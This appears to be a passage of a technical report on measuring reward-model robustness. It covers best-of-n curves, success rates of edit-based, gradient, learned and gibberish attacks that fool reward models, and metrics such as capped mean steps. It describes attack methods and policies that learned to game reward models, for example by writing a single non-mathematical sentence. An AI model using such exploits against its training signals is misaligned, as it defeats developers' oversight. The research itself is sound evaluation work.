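| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Tail excess, in points | Peak n | Fall from peak to n = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
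| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-RM-7B rose and then fell by a margin that passed the simultaneous test (interval 1.8 to 10.0 points). Skywork-Llama-8B also rose and then fell, but its fall did not pass the test. The other four did best at n = 1, so choosing a program at random worked better than using the reward model at any larger budget. These four include Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, so large size did not prevent this result.

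The wrong programs that these reward models scored highly looked polished. Compared with other wrong programs, they were about 13% longer and were more likely to run without a syntax error, define the requested function and include a description of it. But they were 13 percentage points less likely to include examples or checks. These are only correlations and don't show which features the reward models responded to. The PPE prompts asked for comments explaining each part of the code, because some models otherwise wrote nearly identical programs. These comments may have given the reward models more surface polish to react to.

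The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. For Eurus-RM-7B, the tail excess was +13.0 points on Llama-3-8B's programs and −12.7 on Claude-3-Haiku's. Its score fell 1.1 points from the peak to n = 32 on Llama-3-8B's programs and 17.8 on Claude-3-Haiku's. The tail excess of the other five reward models also changed sign depending on which model wrote the programs. This dependence probably explains why most of the reversals between maximum and end score are on Claude-3-Haiku's answers. InternLM2-7B loses 10.3 points between its maximum and end score on those answers, compared with 2.7 on Llama-3-8B's. A budget measured as safe with one policy may therefore be unsafe with another.

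The other 59 combinations showed no such problem up to n = 32, so harmful selection was uncommon within the range these pools can test.

### Whether rank accuracy would have been enough

These pools also supply the best evidence against the need for curves. Gui and colleagues tested whether the tail excess could predict where a limit on n would help. They split each combination's prompts into two halves. If the tail excess was negative in one half, they chose the best limit on n from that half and measured the gain on the other. Each half took both roles, which gave 130 tests. The chosen limit produced a gain clearly above zero in nine of them, eight of which were on MBPP+.

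The tail excess identified these nine cases with a ROC AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for plain rank accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The interval for the difference runs from −0.003 to 0.042, so the true difference could be zero. The tail excess also scored higher on average precision, which puts more weight on finding rare cases without false alarms (0.825 against 0.747), but the interval for that difference also included zero. With only nine positive cases, the test could have missed a real advantage for the tail excess. Still, an evaluator using only rank accuracy would have found nearly all the risky combinations.

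The table of coding results shows why. A prompt's best-of-n curve falls between n = 1 and n = 2 exactly when rank accuracy on that prompt is below 50%. The four reward models whose curves fell from the start all had rank accuracies below 50%, and the two whose curves peaked at n = 2 were barely above it. These models ranked programs badly throughout, not only among the highest-scored ones.

Rank accuracy also predicts the ranking of reward models at n = 32 fairly well. In PPE's appendix tables, ROC AUC and the end score give opposite orders for 40 of the 312 pairs. The end scores differ by four points or more in only ten of those 40, and in all ten the ROC AUCs differ by 0.03 or less.

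Some evidence, however, suggests that rank accuracy doesn't reliably predict how a curve behaves. Without the question, Tulu had almost the same rank accuracy on GSM8K (56.9%) as on MATH-500 (58.1%), but its curve fell by only 0.2 points on GSM8K and by 6.0 on MATH-500. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the optimized policy, in experiments with a simulated true reward. Rank accuracy also can't show where a curve peaks. It might indicate that Eurus-RM-7B is risky on code, but not that the best budget there is n = 2.

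The small pools also favour rank accuracy. With only 32 answers per prompt, a fault confined to the top 0.1% of the ranking would hardly show in either measurement, so we can't tell from PPE whether real reward models have such faults.

The scores alone can't replace the correctness labels. Gui and colleagues also tried to predict risk from the spread of the highest scores, ignoring correctness, and got an ROC AUC of 0.355, which is worse than chance.

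Limiting n helped little overall because few combinations were at risk. Compared with always using n = 32, the limits raised correctness by 0.9 points on average across all 65 combinations and by 9.2 points in the six with a negative tail excess. A softened selection rule that sometimes picks lower-scoring answers did about as well, with gains of 0.7 and 9.2 points.

Rank accuracy needs only two scored answers per prompt, one right and one wrong, while the curve needs the whole pool. This makes rank accuracy a good first check when there are many reward models to evaluate. Once an evaluator has scored and labelled a full pool, reporting the curve alongside rank accuracy and the end score takes no further model calls.

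## Direct attacks that edit rejected responses

Fixed pools contain ordinary answers, so they reveal only the errors that ordinary sampling finds. A direct attack searches for errors by editing a bad response until the reward model scores it above a good one. Tamber and colleagues ran such attacks on several reward models and recorded how often the attacks succeeded and how many steps they took.

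### How the search works

Tamber and colleagues used 100 prompts from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, each with one chosen and three rejected responses, which gave every attack 300 responses to edit. At each step, the search keeps the 16 highest-scoring versions of a response as starting points for the next. The limit is 512 steps, and an attack that still fails by then counts as 512 in the average.

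Three of the attacks differ only in the edits they try. Rudimentary edits are simple changes to characters and words. Gradient-guided swaps replace tokens (words or parts of words) using the reward model's gradients, so the attacker needs access to its weights. In language-model swaps, a separate language model proposes replacements that fit the context, which keeps the text more readable. A fourth attack, which has no step budget, inserts an unrelated sentence into the chosen response and succeeds if the score rises at all.

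The table covers seven reward models built on the same 3-billion-parameter language model. One had only ordinary training, and the others also had adversarial training of the kind named in the first column. "Shifted embeddings" means small changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the model. The combined version uses every method except paraphrases. Average steps are in brackets.

| Adversarial training | Rudimentary edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Sentence insertion |
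|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (97.9) | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) | 2.33% |
| Rudimentary edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71.4) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76.2) | 2.04% |
| Shifted embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (65.8) | 1.99% |
| Sentence insertion | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (73.5) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61.3) | 2.23% |
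| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83.1) | 0.03% |

These models score almost the same on ordinary benchmarks. Their average accuracy on two preference benchmarks ranges from 62.7% to 63.4%, and the model with combined training scores slightly below the one with none.

### When success rate and average steps disagree

Under rudimentary edits, combined training cut the attack success rate from 93.3% to 62.7% and raised the average number of steps from 98 to 276. The combined model is the most robust by both measures. Under language-model swaps, the most robust model depends on the measure. Attacks succeed least often against the model trained on rudimentary edits (96.0%, compared with 97.0% for the combined model), but the combined model takes more steps to attack (83.1, compared with 71.4).

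The average counts failures as 512 steps, which makes it a form of area summary, as the next section shows. The two curves must therefore cross in this sample. At some smaller budget the attack succeeds more often against the model trained on rudimentary edits, but at 512 steps it succeeds more often against the combined model.

This reversal may be noise. One percentage point is three attacks out of 300, and the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points even if the attacks are independent. A few cases can also shift the average, which rises by about 1.5 steps if one attack fails instead of succeeding after 50 steps. Such reversals are rare. Comparing seven models in pairs under each of three editing attacks gives 63 comparisons, and the two measures give opposite orders in only three. All three involve the model trained on rudimentary edits under language-model swaps, and the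 success rates within each pair differ by at most 1.7 points.

An attacker who can choose the method would use language-model swaps, which succeed at least 96% of the time against all seven models. The success rate at 512 steps is therefore a poor measure of which model is harder to attack. The average number of steps still distinguishes them, since the attack needs about 70% more steps against the combined model than against the one with no adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues say they set a large budget to compare the number of edits.

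The researchers logged the step at which each attack succeeded, so they could have drawn the full curves without running more attacks. They published only the final success rates and the averages, so readers can tell that two curves cross but not where.

### Rankings that depend on the attack

Changing the type of attack reorders the 3-billion-parameter models more convincingly than changing the summary does. Rudimentary edits succeed against 67.0% of responses for the model trained on such edits and 85.0% for the model trained on sentence insertion. Sentence insertion reverses the order, with success rates of 1.79% for the first model and 0.03% for the second. Each model is much more robust than the other to the attack it was trained on, and an effort curve for only one attack would not show this reversal.

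This also happens to some extent between models with no known adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of public reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs.

| Size | Rudimentary edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Sentence insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) | 0.46% |
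| 3 billion | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) | 2.01% |

The 3-billion-parameter model is the most robust to all three kinds of edits, but the smallest model is the most robust to sentence insertion. The largest model ranks second under rudimentary edits and language-model swaps, and last under the other two attacks. These changes in ranking are less certain than the one between the adversarially trained models, because each includes at least one close result. For example, the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models are two points apart under rudimentary edits, and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models are 0.1 points apart under sentence insertion. The clearest finding is that the largest model is not the most robust under any of the four attacks.

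The gradient-guided results also show that models with similar final success rates can take different amounts of effort to attack. At 512 steps, attacks succeed at nearly equal rates on the smallest and largest models, 86.3% and 88.0%. But successful attacks take an average of about 185 steps on the smallest model and 119 on the largest. A 150-step limit would probably have separated the two models more clearly.

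*HARVE* (2026) found similar unevenness without any search, using a fixed set of responses written to exploit reward models. On average, eight public models scored the good response higher between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time. But one of them, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, did so only 21.4% of the time in the "hedge stripping" category. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model did worse than several smaller models in most categories.

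### Weak attacks and false robustness

Tamber and colleagues also compared two search budgets, but they attacked text retrievers, which score passages for relevance to a search query, rather than reward models. They used rudimentary edits to attack an ordinary retriever and one with strong adversarial training against such edits. The larger budget allowed the attack 16 times as many queries as the smaller one.

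| Search | Most queries per attack | Ordinary retriever | Adversarially trained retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 steps, 64 candidates each | 8,192 | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| Up to 512 steps, 256 candidates each | 131,072 | 99.66% | 78.01% |

The trained retriever looks nearly secure under the smaller search but fails on more than three-quarters of passages under the larger one. The two retrievers rank in the same order under both searches, so a tester who ran only the smaller one would have picked the right retriever but badly overestimated its robustness.

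The gap shrank from 63 points to 22, partly because the ordinary retriever could hardly get worse. Of the 291 attacked passages, the attack with the larger search failed on one for the ordinary retriever and 64 for the trained one, so training still made a real difference.

*JevAdvBench* (2026) reports a similar effect for decision models, which are not reward models either. A single attempt changed 13.1% of decisions, attacks that ended within the first 24 queries changed 29.0%, and the full search changed 43.2%. Search helped linguistic attacks a lot, which worked only 0.8% of the time on a single attempt. It helped hijacking attacks least, which already worked about a quarter of the time. A single-attempt test would make a model that is weak against linguistic attacks look safer than one that is weak against hijacking. On undefended image encoders, short attacks also missed failures that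 longer ones found.

### Attacks that learn

The attacks so far edit one response at a time. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores high and a second reward model scores low. An attack succeeds only if a separate judge of quality disagrees with the target's preference.

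They first attacked an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 128 prompts, using a larger reward model as the true reward. Rewriting responses in another style never succeeded, and replacing words with synonyms succeeded on 18.8% of prompts. Training a policy against the reward model for three times the usual number of steps succeeded on 7.6%. The learned attack succeeded on all 128 prompts. Depending on the attack, an evaluator could have reported anything from complete robustness to none. Budget doesn't fully explain the gap, because training the attacker took about 12 hours on 16 GPUs, the same as an ordinary policy training run.

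Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three public reward models and had both people and language models judge the results.

| Reward model | Learned attack, human judges | Learned attack, Llama 405B as judge | Synonym attack, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 100% | 99% | 19.6% |
| Llama-Nemotron-70B | 83.0% | 24% | 13.2% |
| Nemotron-340B | 78.9% | 82% | 17.9% |

Human judgments show the two Nemotron models to be about equally vulnerable, though people judged only about 50 responses for each and the standard errors are over five points. With Llama 405B as the judge, the 70-billion-parameter model looks far more robust. The choice of judge can therefore change a ranking even when the attack and its budget stay the same. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the attacks may also fool language-model judges.

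Tamber and colleagues assume that an edited response is still worse than the chosen one, so they don't need to choose a judge. This assumption is weakest for language-model swaps, which leave the text readable. In one of the paper's examples, such edits added warnings and disclaimers to an unsafe answer, so part of the higher score may have been deserved. Some of the successes counted in the 96% to 99% success rates may therefore not be reward-model errors.

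Bukharin and colleagues write that the only reliable way known so far to measure robustness is to time how long reinforcement learning runs before the policy starts exploiting the reward model, which is a budget-to-failure. With reward models hardened by their attacks, training could run for about three times as many steps. In the experiments with a simulated true reward, the hardened model raised the best score only slightly but mostly prevented the later decline, so comparing the models at their best budgets would have shown little benefit.

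They plotted attack success against rounds of adversarial training, not attack budget. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. This shows that the training defends against this attack at the budget they used, but a different or longer attack might still succeed.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, plot an effort curve, but for only one reward model. They also trained an attacker with reinforcement learning, but let it produce meaningless text. Their main target was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. An attack succeeded if it scored higher than a GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. The attacker's success rate rose from 1.1% before training to 100% (all 800 responses) by the end. Random strings of tokens never succeeded, so testing with random text would not have revealed the problem.

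Response length also acted as a hidden budget. Zhang and colleagues scored shortened copies of finished attacks from a second version of the method. At every length they tested up to 1,792 tokens, the attacks' average score stayed below the GPT-5 average of 17.5. It then jumped from about 7 at 1,792 tokens to above 30 at the full 2,048. An evaluator who cut responses off at 1,792 tokens would have missed the reward model's failure on these texts, although an attacker trained at the shorter length might have found other successful attacks.

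### Process reward models

*Reward Under Attack* comes closest to reporting a set of effort curves. It tests three process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, at several budgets. The attack adds optimized tokens to flawed solutions of competition mathematics problems. The table shows the change in average score on eight problems held out from the search for those tokens.

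| Tokens added | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.030 | −0.059 | +0.022 |
| 50 | +0.224 | +0.070 | −0.006 |
| 100 | +0.619 | +0.058 | −0.042 |

Skywork 7B is the most resistant model at one token, and Qwen 7B is the most resistant at 50 and 100. This apparent reversal, which a single budget would hide, could easily be chance because there are only eight problems and the changes are below 0.1. The scores also measure different things, since Skywork's models estimate the probability of eventual success and Qwen's checks whether each step is correct. The collapse of the smallest model between 1 and 100 tokens is much clearer.

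Reinforcement learning exposed a weakness in the Qwen model that the added tokens had not. The model scores a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step, so inflating one step does not help if another remains low. A policy trained on this score instead learned to maximize it by writing a single opening sentence with no mathematics. Within 100 training steps, the score reached its maximum while accuracy fell to zero. Under the smallest Skywork model, the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions, and accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. These runs show that resistance to added tokens does not predict resistance to training, but they are weak evidence of which model does more damage, because accuracy was near zero throughout both.

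*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains an attacker alongside the reward model. The attacker is a generator that learns to corrupt correct reasoning steps so that the reward model still accepts them, while the reward model learns to detect the corrupted steps. Because both models change during training, the attacker's success rate over that period is not an effort curve for either one.

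None of these studies plots attack success against budget for several reward models under the same attack. Zhang and colleagues report a curve for only one model, *Reward Under Attack* covers three models but few budgets and problems, and Tamber and colleagues cover many models but report only two summaries of each curve.

### Why a measured curve is a lower bound

As with image classifiers, the measured success rate is a lower bound at every budget, because an attack can miss edits that would have worked. The search by Tamber and colleagues tries 256 candidates per step, so it covers only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. It also discards most candidates at each step, including some that later edits might have turned into successes.

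An attack's success rate is only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, which matters more for comparisons than for single models. If an attack succeeds on 60% of responses for reward model A and 80% for reward model B, then B's true vulnerability is at least 80%, but A's could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. The result shows that B is weak, but not that A is stronger. A crossing between two measured curves has the same limitation, because the search may suit one model better at small budgets and the other at large ones.

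*Reward Under Attack* gives direct evidence that its search was incomplete. An attacker allowed up to 100 tokens can always use fewer, so the best achievable score cannot fall as the limit rises. Yet on the problems used for the search, Qwen's average score was 0.658 for the unchanged solutions and 0.437 with 100 optimized tokens added. Qwen's apparent resistance may therefore partly reflect a poor search.

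An evaluator can tighten the bound by running several attacks and recording, for each response, the smallest budget at which any of them succeeds. This budget should include the queries spent on all the attacks. Even this combined curve cannot certify safety. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes what an evaluator can audit with a diverse archive of known failures from what the archive can certify.

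### Policies trained against hardened reward models

Tamber and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's resistance to attack helps in ordinary policy training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size that had no adversarial training, and against versions that had combined adversarial training at medium and high strength. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the policies' responses to 1,774 prompts.

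| Adversarial training | KL penalty | Preferred to the policy from the ordinary reward model | Tied | Less preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

All four advantages are statistically significant but modest, at 0.07 to 0.10 on a scale from −2 to 2. Medium and high strength did not differ significantly.

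The link to attack resistance is indirect because the attack results above are for the 3-billion-parameter versions. The medium-strength 8-billion-parameter reward model was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary one on preference benchmarks (67.8% versus 66.9%), which might explain its advantage. But the high-strength model was barely more accurate (67.1%) and its policies did about as well, so robustness probably contributed.

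These comparisons cover only the end of each training run, so they can't show whether the advantage grows with optimization. The advantage was slightly smaller under the weaker KL penalty, at 0.07 compared with 0.10. If it came from preventing overoptimization, it should be larger there, because a weaker penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point. However, two penalty settings are too few to establish a trend.

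## Calculation: how areas, thresholds and end scores choose different winners

For a few pairs of the reward models that Tamber and colleagues attacked, the final success rate and the average number of steps gave opposite rankings. This section uses invented examples to show how this happens. The invented curves are exact, so none of the disagreements come from sampling error.

### Five summaries of a curve

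*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), a guide to comparing optimization algorithms, describes two ways to take a measurement from a graph of quality against effort. A vertical cut measures the quality reached at a fixed budget, and a horizontal cut measures the budget needed to reach a fixed quality. The end score is a vertical cut, budget-to-failure is a horizontal cut, and an area summary averages many vertical cuts.

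| Summary | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| End score | Value of the curve at the largest budget tested | How does the reward model do under the most effort tested? |
| Peak height | Highest true reward at any tested budget | How good is the result if the developer stops at the best budget? |
| Peak location | Budget at which true reward is highest | When does more optimization stop helping? |
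| Area summary | Average or integral of the curve over a stated range | How does the reward model do across the whole range? |
| Budget-to-failure | Smallest budget at which the curve reaches a stated failure level | How much effort does it take to cause that much failure? |

An attack success curve never falls, so the two peak summaries apply only to true reward. A true-reward curve usually starts low, so budget-to-failure needs a more careful definition, such as the first budget at which the curve drops back below a stated level after reaching it.

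*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of attack success. ASR@b is the share of items on which an attack succeeds within b calls to its target. The other measure is the average number of calls to first success, with items on which the attack never succeeds counted at the maximum budget B. The examples here use the same definitions with steps in place of calls, and refer to the average as the capped mean.

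### Early failure and late failure

Suppose an attack runs for at most 512 steps. Reward model X fails on 40% of items at step 1 and on no others. Reward model Y fails on nothing until step 400, when it fails on 60% of items at once. The capped means are

X: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 512 = 307.6

Y: 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 512 = 444.8.

| Summary | X | Y | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate at 512 steps | 40% | 60% | X |
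| Capped mean steps | 307.6 | 444.8 | Y |
| Steps to 10% failure | 1 | 400 | Y |
| Steps to 50% failure | Not reached | 400 | X |

All four rows are correct, and the right choice depends on the attacker. If an operator blocks users after 100 attempts, Y never fails and X fails on 40% of items. If attackers can run all 512 steps, X fails less often.

The two thresholds give different winners because the curves cross at step 400. Y wins at any threshold up to 40%, and X wins at any threshold above 40% and up to 60%. Above 60%, neither model fails within the test, so they tie.

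### Why the capped mean is an area

Let T be the step at which the attack first succeeds on an item, with T infinite if it never does. Of the whole numbers b from 0 to B − 1, exactly min(T, B) are smaller than T. If T is at most B, these are the T numbers from 0 to T − 1, and if T is larger than B, they are all B numbers. This count is the item's contribution to the capped mean.

Averaging over items gives, for each b, the share of items that still resist after b steps. That share is 1 − ASR@b, so

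capped mean = Σ (1 − ASR@b), summed over b from 0 to B − 1.

Each term is a strip one step wide between the success curve and the 100% line, so the sum is the area above the curve. For X, the strip at b = 0 has height 1 and the other 511 have height 0.6, which gives 1 + 306.6 = 307.6. For Y, 400 strips have height 1 and 112 have height 0.4, which gives 400 + 44.8 = 444.8.

In *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms*, López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues (2024) exchange the order of two sums to prove a similar result: the average of the areas for individual runs equals the area for the combined curve. An evaluator can therefore store one number per item and add new items later without redrawing the curve.

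Medical statisticians use a continuous version. In *Restricted mean survival time*, Royston and Parmar (2013) recommend comparing treatments by average survival time up to a stated limit, which equals the area under the survival curve up to that limit. Patients still alive correspond to items that still resist the attack.

The identity also implies that if success rate and capped mean rank two models' robustness in opposite orders, their curves must cross. If one model's success curve were lower at every step, that model would have both the lower final success rate and the larger area above its curve, and therefore the larger capped mean. *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* notes that the difference between two capped means is a signed area, which can change sign when the curves cross before the limit.

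Calculating the area exactly requires the success step for every item. An evaluator with only a few points on the curve must estimate the rest. Drawing straight lines between readings at 0, 256 and 512 steps would give X a capped mean of 358.4 instead of 307.6, because the lines spread X's immediate failures over the first 256 steps.

### Items that never fail

An item that resists for 512 steps might have failed at step 513 or never. The uncapped mean number of steps to failure is therefore unknown, and it is infinite if even one item can never fail. *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* explains that setting the limit within the observed period avoids extrapolating beyond the data. The capped mean describes only the first B steps, so a report has to state B.

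Leaving out the items that never fail can make a reward model look less robust when it has improved. Suppose half of a model's items fail at step 100 and half at step 300, for an average of 200. Adversarial training then makes the second half resist every attack. The average over successful attacks falls to 100, while the capped mean rises from 200 to 306.

The median, which is the budget-to-failure at 50%, avoids the problem if at least half of the items fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends the mean or median distance as the most useful single number for image attacks with no limit on perturbation size, since those attacks should always succeed eventually. Attacks on reward models are not guaranteed to succeed, and X has no median within 512 steps.

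Another method comes from research on optimization algorithms. *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019) calculates an expected running time from r runs, s of them successful:

(r − s)/s × B + average steps of the successful runs.

This equals the capped mean divided by the success rate. It comes to 769 steps for X and 741.3 for Y. X is now slightly ahead, even though Y was far ahead on the capped mean.

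The formula gives the expected number of steps for an attacker who needs just one success on any item, tries items at random, and gives up on each after 512 steps. Such an attacker would do better to give up sooner. With a limit of one step per item, the expected total against X is only 1/0.4 = 2.5 steps. The best limit against Y is 400 steps per item, with an expected total of 667. Hansen and colleagues warn that this kind of figure can depend heavily on when unsuccessful runs stop.

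The formula also assumes that another attempt can succeed after an earlier one fails. That is reasonable when the attacker moves to a new item, but not when the attacker keeps searching an item on which no edit would fool the reward model.

### Early peak and late peak

The second example uses the quadratic form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n curves. With d = √KL, let the true reward gained under two invented reward models be

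A = 1.2d − 0.4d²

B = 0.8d − 0.2d².

As before, αd − βd² peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). A therefore peaks at d = 1.5 with a height of 0.9, and B at d = 2 with a height of 0.8. The curves cross at d = 2, or about n = 147, with A ahead at smaller budgets and B ahead at larger ones.

At n = 1,024, KL is 5.93 and d is 2.436. The area over d up to that point is αd²/2 − βd³/3.

| Summary | A | B | Ahead |
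|---|---|---|---|
| Peak height | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |
| Peak location | n ≈ 25 | n ≈ 147 | B |
| End score, test ending at n = 16 | 0.89 | 0.72 | A |
| End score, test ending at n = 1,024 | 0.55 | 0.76 | B |
| Area over d up to n = 1,024 | 1.63 | 1.41 | A |
| Drops back below 0.7 | n ≈ 354 | n ≈ 4,140 | B |
| Drops back below 0.85 | n ≈ 83 | Never reaches 0.85 | A |

A developer who can measure true reward and stop at the best budget should use A, which gives the better result with about a sixth of the samples. Peak height describes this situation. Without those measurements, the developer may go past the peak, in which case B loses less.

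A later peak is not an advantage in itself. At n = 147, where B peaks, A is already declining but is still as good as B. Developers can use the peak's location to decide where to stop, but not to judge how good the result is there.

### What the shape adds

Very different curves can have the same area. Suppose a third reward model, Z, resists every attack for 307 steps and then fails on every item at step 308. Its capped mean is 308, almost the same as the 307.6 of X, which fails early and then reaches a plateau. By the end of the test, attacks have succeeded on all of Z's items but only 40% of X's.

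*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) uses the term "robustness cliff" for a collapse just beyond the attack size an image classifier was trained to resist. Y has a perfect record at every budget up to 399 steps, followed by a similar cliff.

The width of the true-reward peak shows how precisely a developer must choose n. A stays within 0.05 of its maximum from about n = 10 to n = 83, and B from about n = 25 to n = 1,400. A developer who doesn't know the best n has much more room for error with B, but none of the five summaries measures this width.

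The slope at the end of the test also matters, because developers may later use larger budgets. At n = 1,024, A's score is falling about four times as fast as B's per unit of d. Increasing n to about 6,900 would lower A's score by another 0.33 and B's by 0.09. A plateau up to the last measured budget is more reassuring than a steep decline, but Gui and colleagues proved that it cannot rule out a later fall.

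### The axis and the upper limit act as weights

An area summary gives equal weight to equal lengths of the horizontal axis, so changing the axis changes how much each budget counts, even when the measurements stay the same. The table gives the average heights of A and B over two ranges, calculated on three axes. The larger range ends at d = 2.8.

| Largest n | Horizontal axis | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
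| 1,024 | √KL | 0.67 | 0.58 | A |
| 1,024 | KL | 0.76 | 0.71 | A |
| 1,024 | n | 0.67 | 0.78 | B |
| About 6,900 | √KL | 0.63 | 0.60 | A |
| About 6,900 | KL | 0.67 | 0.71 | B |
| About 6,900 | n | 0.39 | 0.72 | B |

Moving from √KL to KL multiplies the weight at each distance by 2d, so larger distances count more. Integrating A − B gives a difference in area of d²/5 − d³/15 over √KL and 4d³/15 − d⁴/10 over KL. A therefore leads up to d = 3 on the √KL axis but only up to d = 2.67 on the KL axis. If a test ends at d = 2.8, A has the larger area on the √KL axis and B has the larger area on the KL axis.

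Using n as the axis gives large budgets even more weight. About 86% of the range from 1 to 1,024 lies beyond the crossing at n = 147, so B's lead there outweighs A's lead at small n.

Published summaries of reward models already use different axes. Frick and colleagues average their error measure over n from 1 to 32, while Kim and colleagues integrate over √KL. Over the range from n = 1 to 32, budgets from 16 to 32 get about half the weight when the axis is n and about 14% when it is √KL.

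A logarithmic axis has the opposite effect to an axis of n because it counts each doubling of the budget equally. Hansen and colleagues point out that area on this axis corresponds to a geometric average. The geometric capped mean is about 42 steps for X and 442 for Y, a ratio of more than 10, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary capped means. The ratio is larger because X's failures at step 1 count for much more on this scale.

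The upper limit can also change the ranking. If neither X nor Y fails on any more items, X overtakes Y on the ordinary capped mean once the limit exceeds 1,198 steps. On the geometric version, X would need a limit of more than 64 million steps to overtake Y.

This problem occurs in real medical data. *Comparative Efficacy of Adagrasib and Sotorasib in KRAS G12C-Mutant NSCLC* compared two lung cancer drugs by average survival up to several time limits. Patients on sotorasib did slightly better up to 6 and 12 months, and patients on adagrasib did slightly better up to 18 months. The example shows that the choice of time limit can change which drug scores higher, but none of the differences were statistically significant, so it doesn't show that either drug is better.

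Scionis and colleagues avoid an arbitrary limit by continuing until every classifier in the comparison fails on every image. Extending the range beyond that point adds nothing to any area. Reward-model evaluations often have no such endpoint, because attack success may never reach 100% and true reward may keep changing.

Even with a natural endpoint, the area and the score at one limit can rank classifiers differently. Under the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, Scionis and colleagues' top classifier by area scores 87.7% of the best possible area, and the next scores 83.8%. At the reference limit of 8/255, the top classifier's robust accuracy is 66.7%, below the other's 67.9%. That gap is small enough to be noise, so the two are best treated as tied at that limit. The area separates them because it includes perturbation sizes at which one is clearly better.

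The vertical scale also affects area rankings. Stretching some parts of the scale more than others can reverse a ranking, because it changes the size of one model's lead relative to the other's. The winner of every vertical or horizontal cut stays the same, as long as the stretch preserves the order of values and any threshold moves with the scale. The choice of scale matters most when a gold reward model supplies the true reward, because its units are arbitrary, whereas a share of correct answers has a fixed meaning.

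### Weighting by expected use

Instead of letting the axis set the weights, an evaluator can choose them directly. If w(b) is the share of use expected at budget b, the summary is

R = Σ w(b) · V(b),

where V(b) is the true reward at that budget and the weights add up to 1. The end score puts all the weight on the largest budget, and an average over n gives every n the same weight.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) similarly average a classifier's performance over a probability distribution of perturbation sizes. They suggest a uniform distribution when nothing is known about how the classifier will be used, and they count performance below a minimum useful level as zero. With a minimum of 70% accuracy on CIFAR images, a classifier trained against small perturbations scored higher than classifiers trained against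 larger ones. The latter gained accuracy mostly below 70%, and an ordinary area summary would have included those gains.

Suppose a developer choosing between A and B uses only n = 16 and n = 1,024. A leads by 0.175 at n = 16, and B leads by 0.212 at n = 1,024, so B is the better choice if more than about 45% of use is at n = 1,024. Developers who split their use differently can therefore have good reason to choose different reward models, even if they agree on every measurement.

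The same method can be used to choose between X and Y. Attacks succeed on 40% of X's items at any budget. If a share q of attackers can run 400 steps, attacks succeed on 0.6q of Y's items, so Y is safer when q is below two-thirds. Using the capped mean with a limit of 512 amounts to assuming q is about 22%, the share of the range from step 400 onwards, while using the success rate at 512 steps amounts to assuming it is 100%.

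Weights based on past use are less suitable for determined attackers, who may increase their budget when a small one fails. An operator who expects such attackers should give more weight to the largest budget they could use.

### When one number is enough

If one reward model's true-reward curve lies above another's over the whole relevant range, the choice of summary hardly matters. The higher curve has the higher end score, the higher peak, the larger area on any axis and the higher weighted average under any weights. For attack success, the lower curve is better. The model with that curve has the lower success rate and the larger capped mean, and it never reaches a failure threshold sooner than the other model.

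Peak location is an exception because a curve that is lower everywhere can still peak later. Budget-to-failure for true reward is reliable only if the better model's curve has a single peak. If that curve dips below the threshold and recovers, the better model can have an earlier failure budget even though its curve is higher at every budget.

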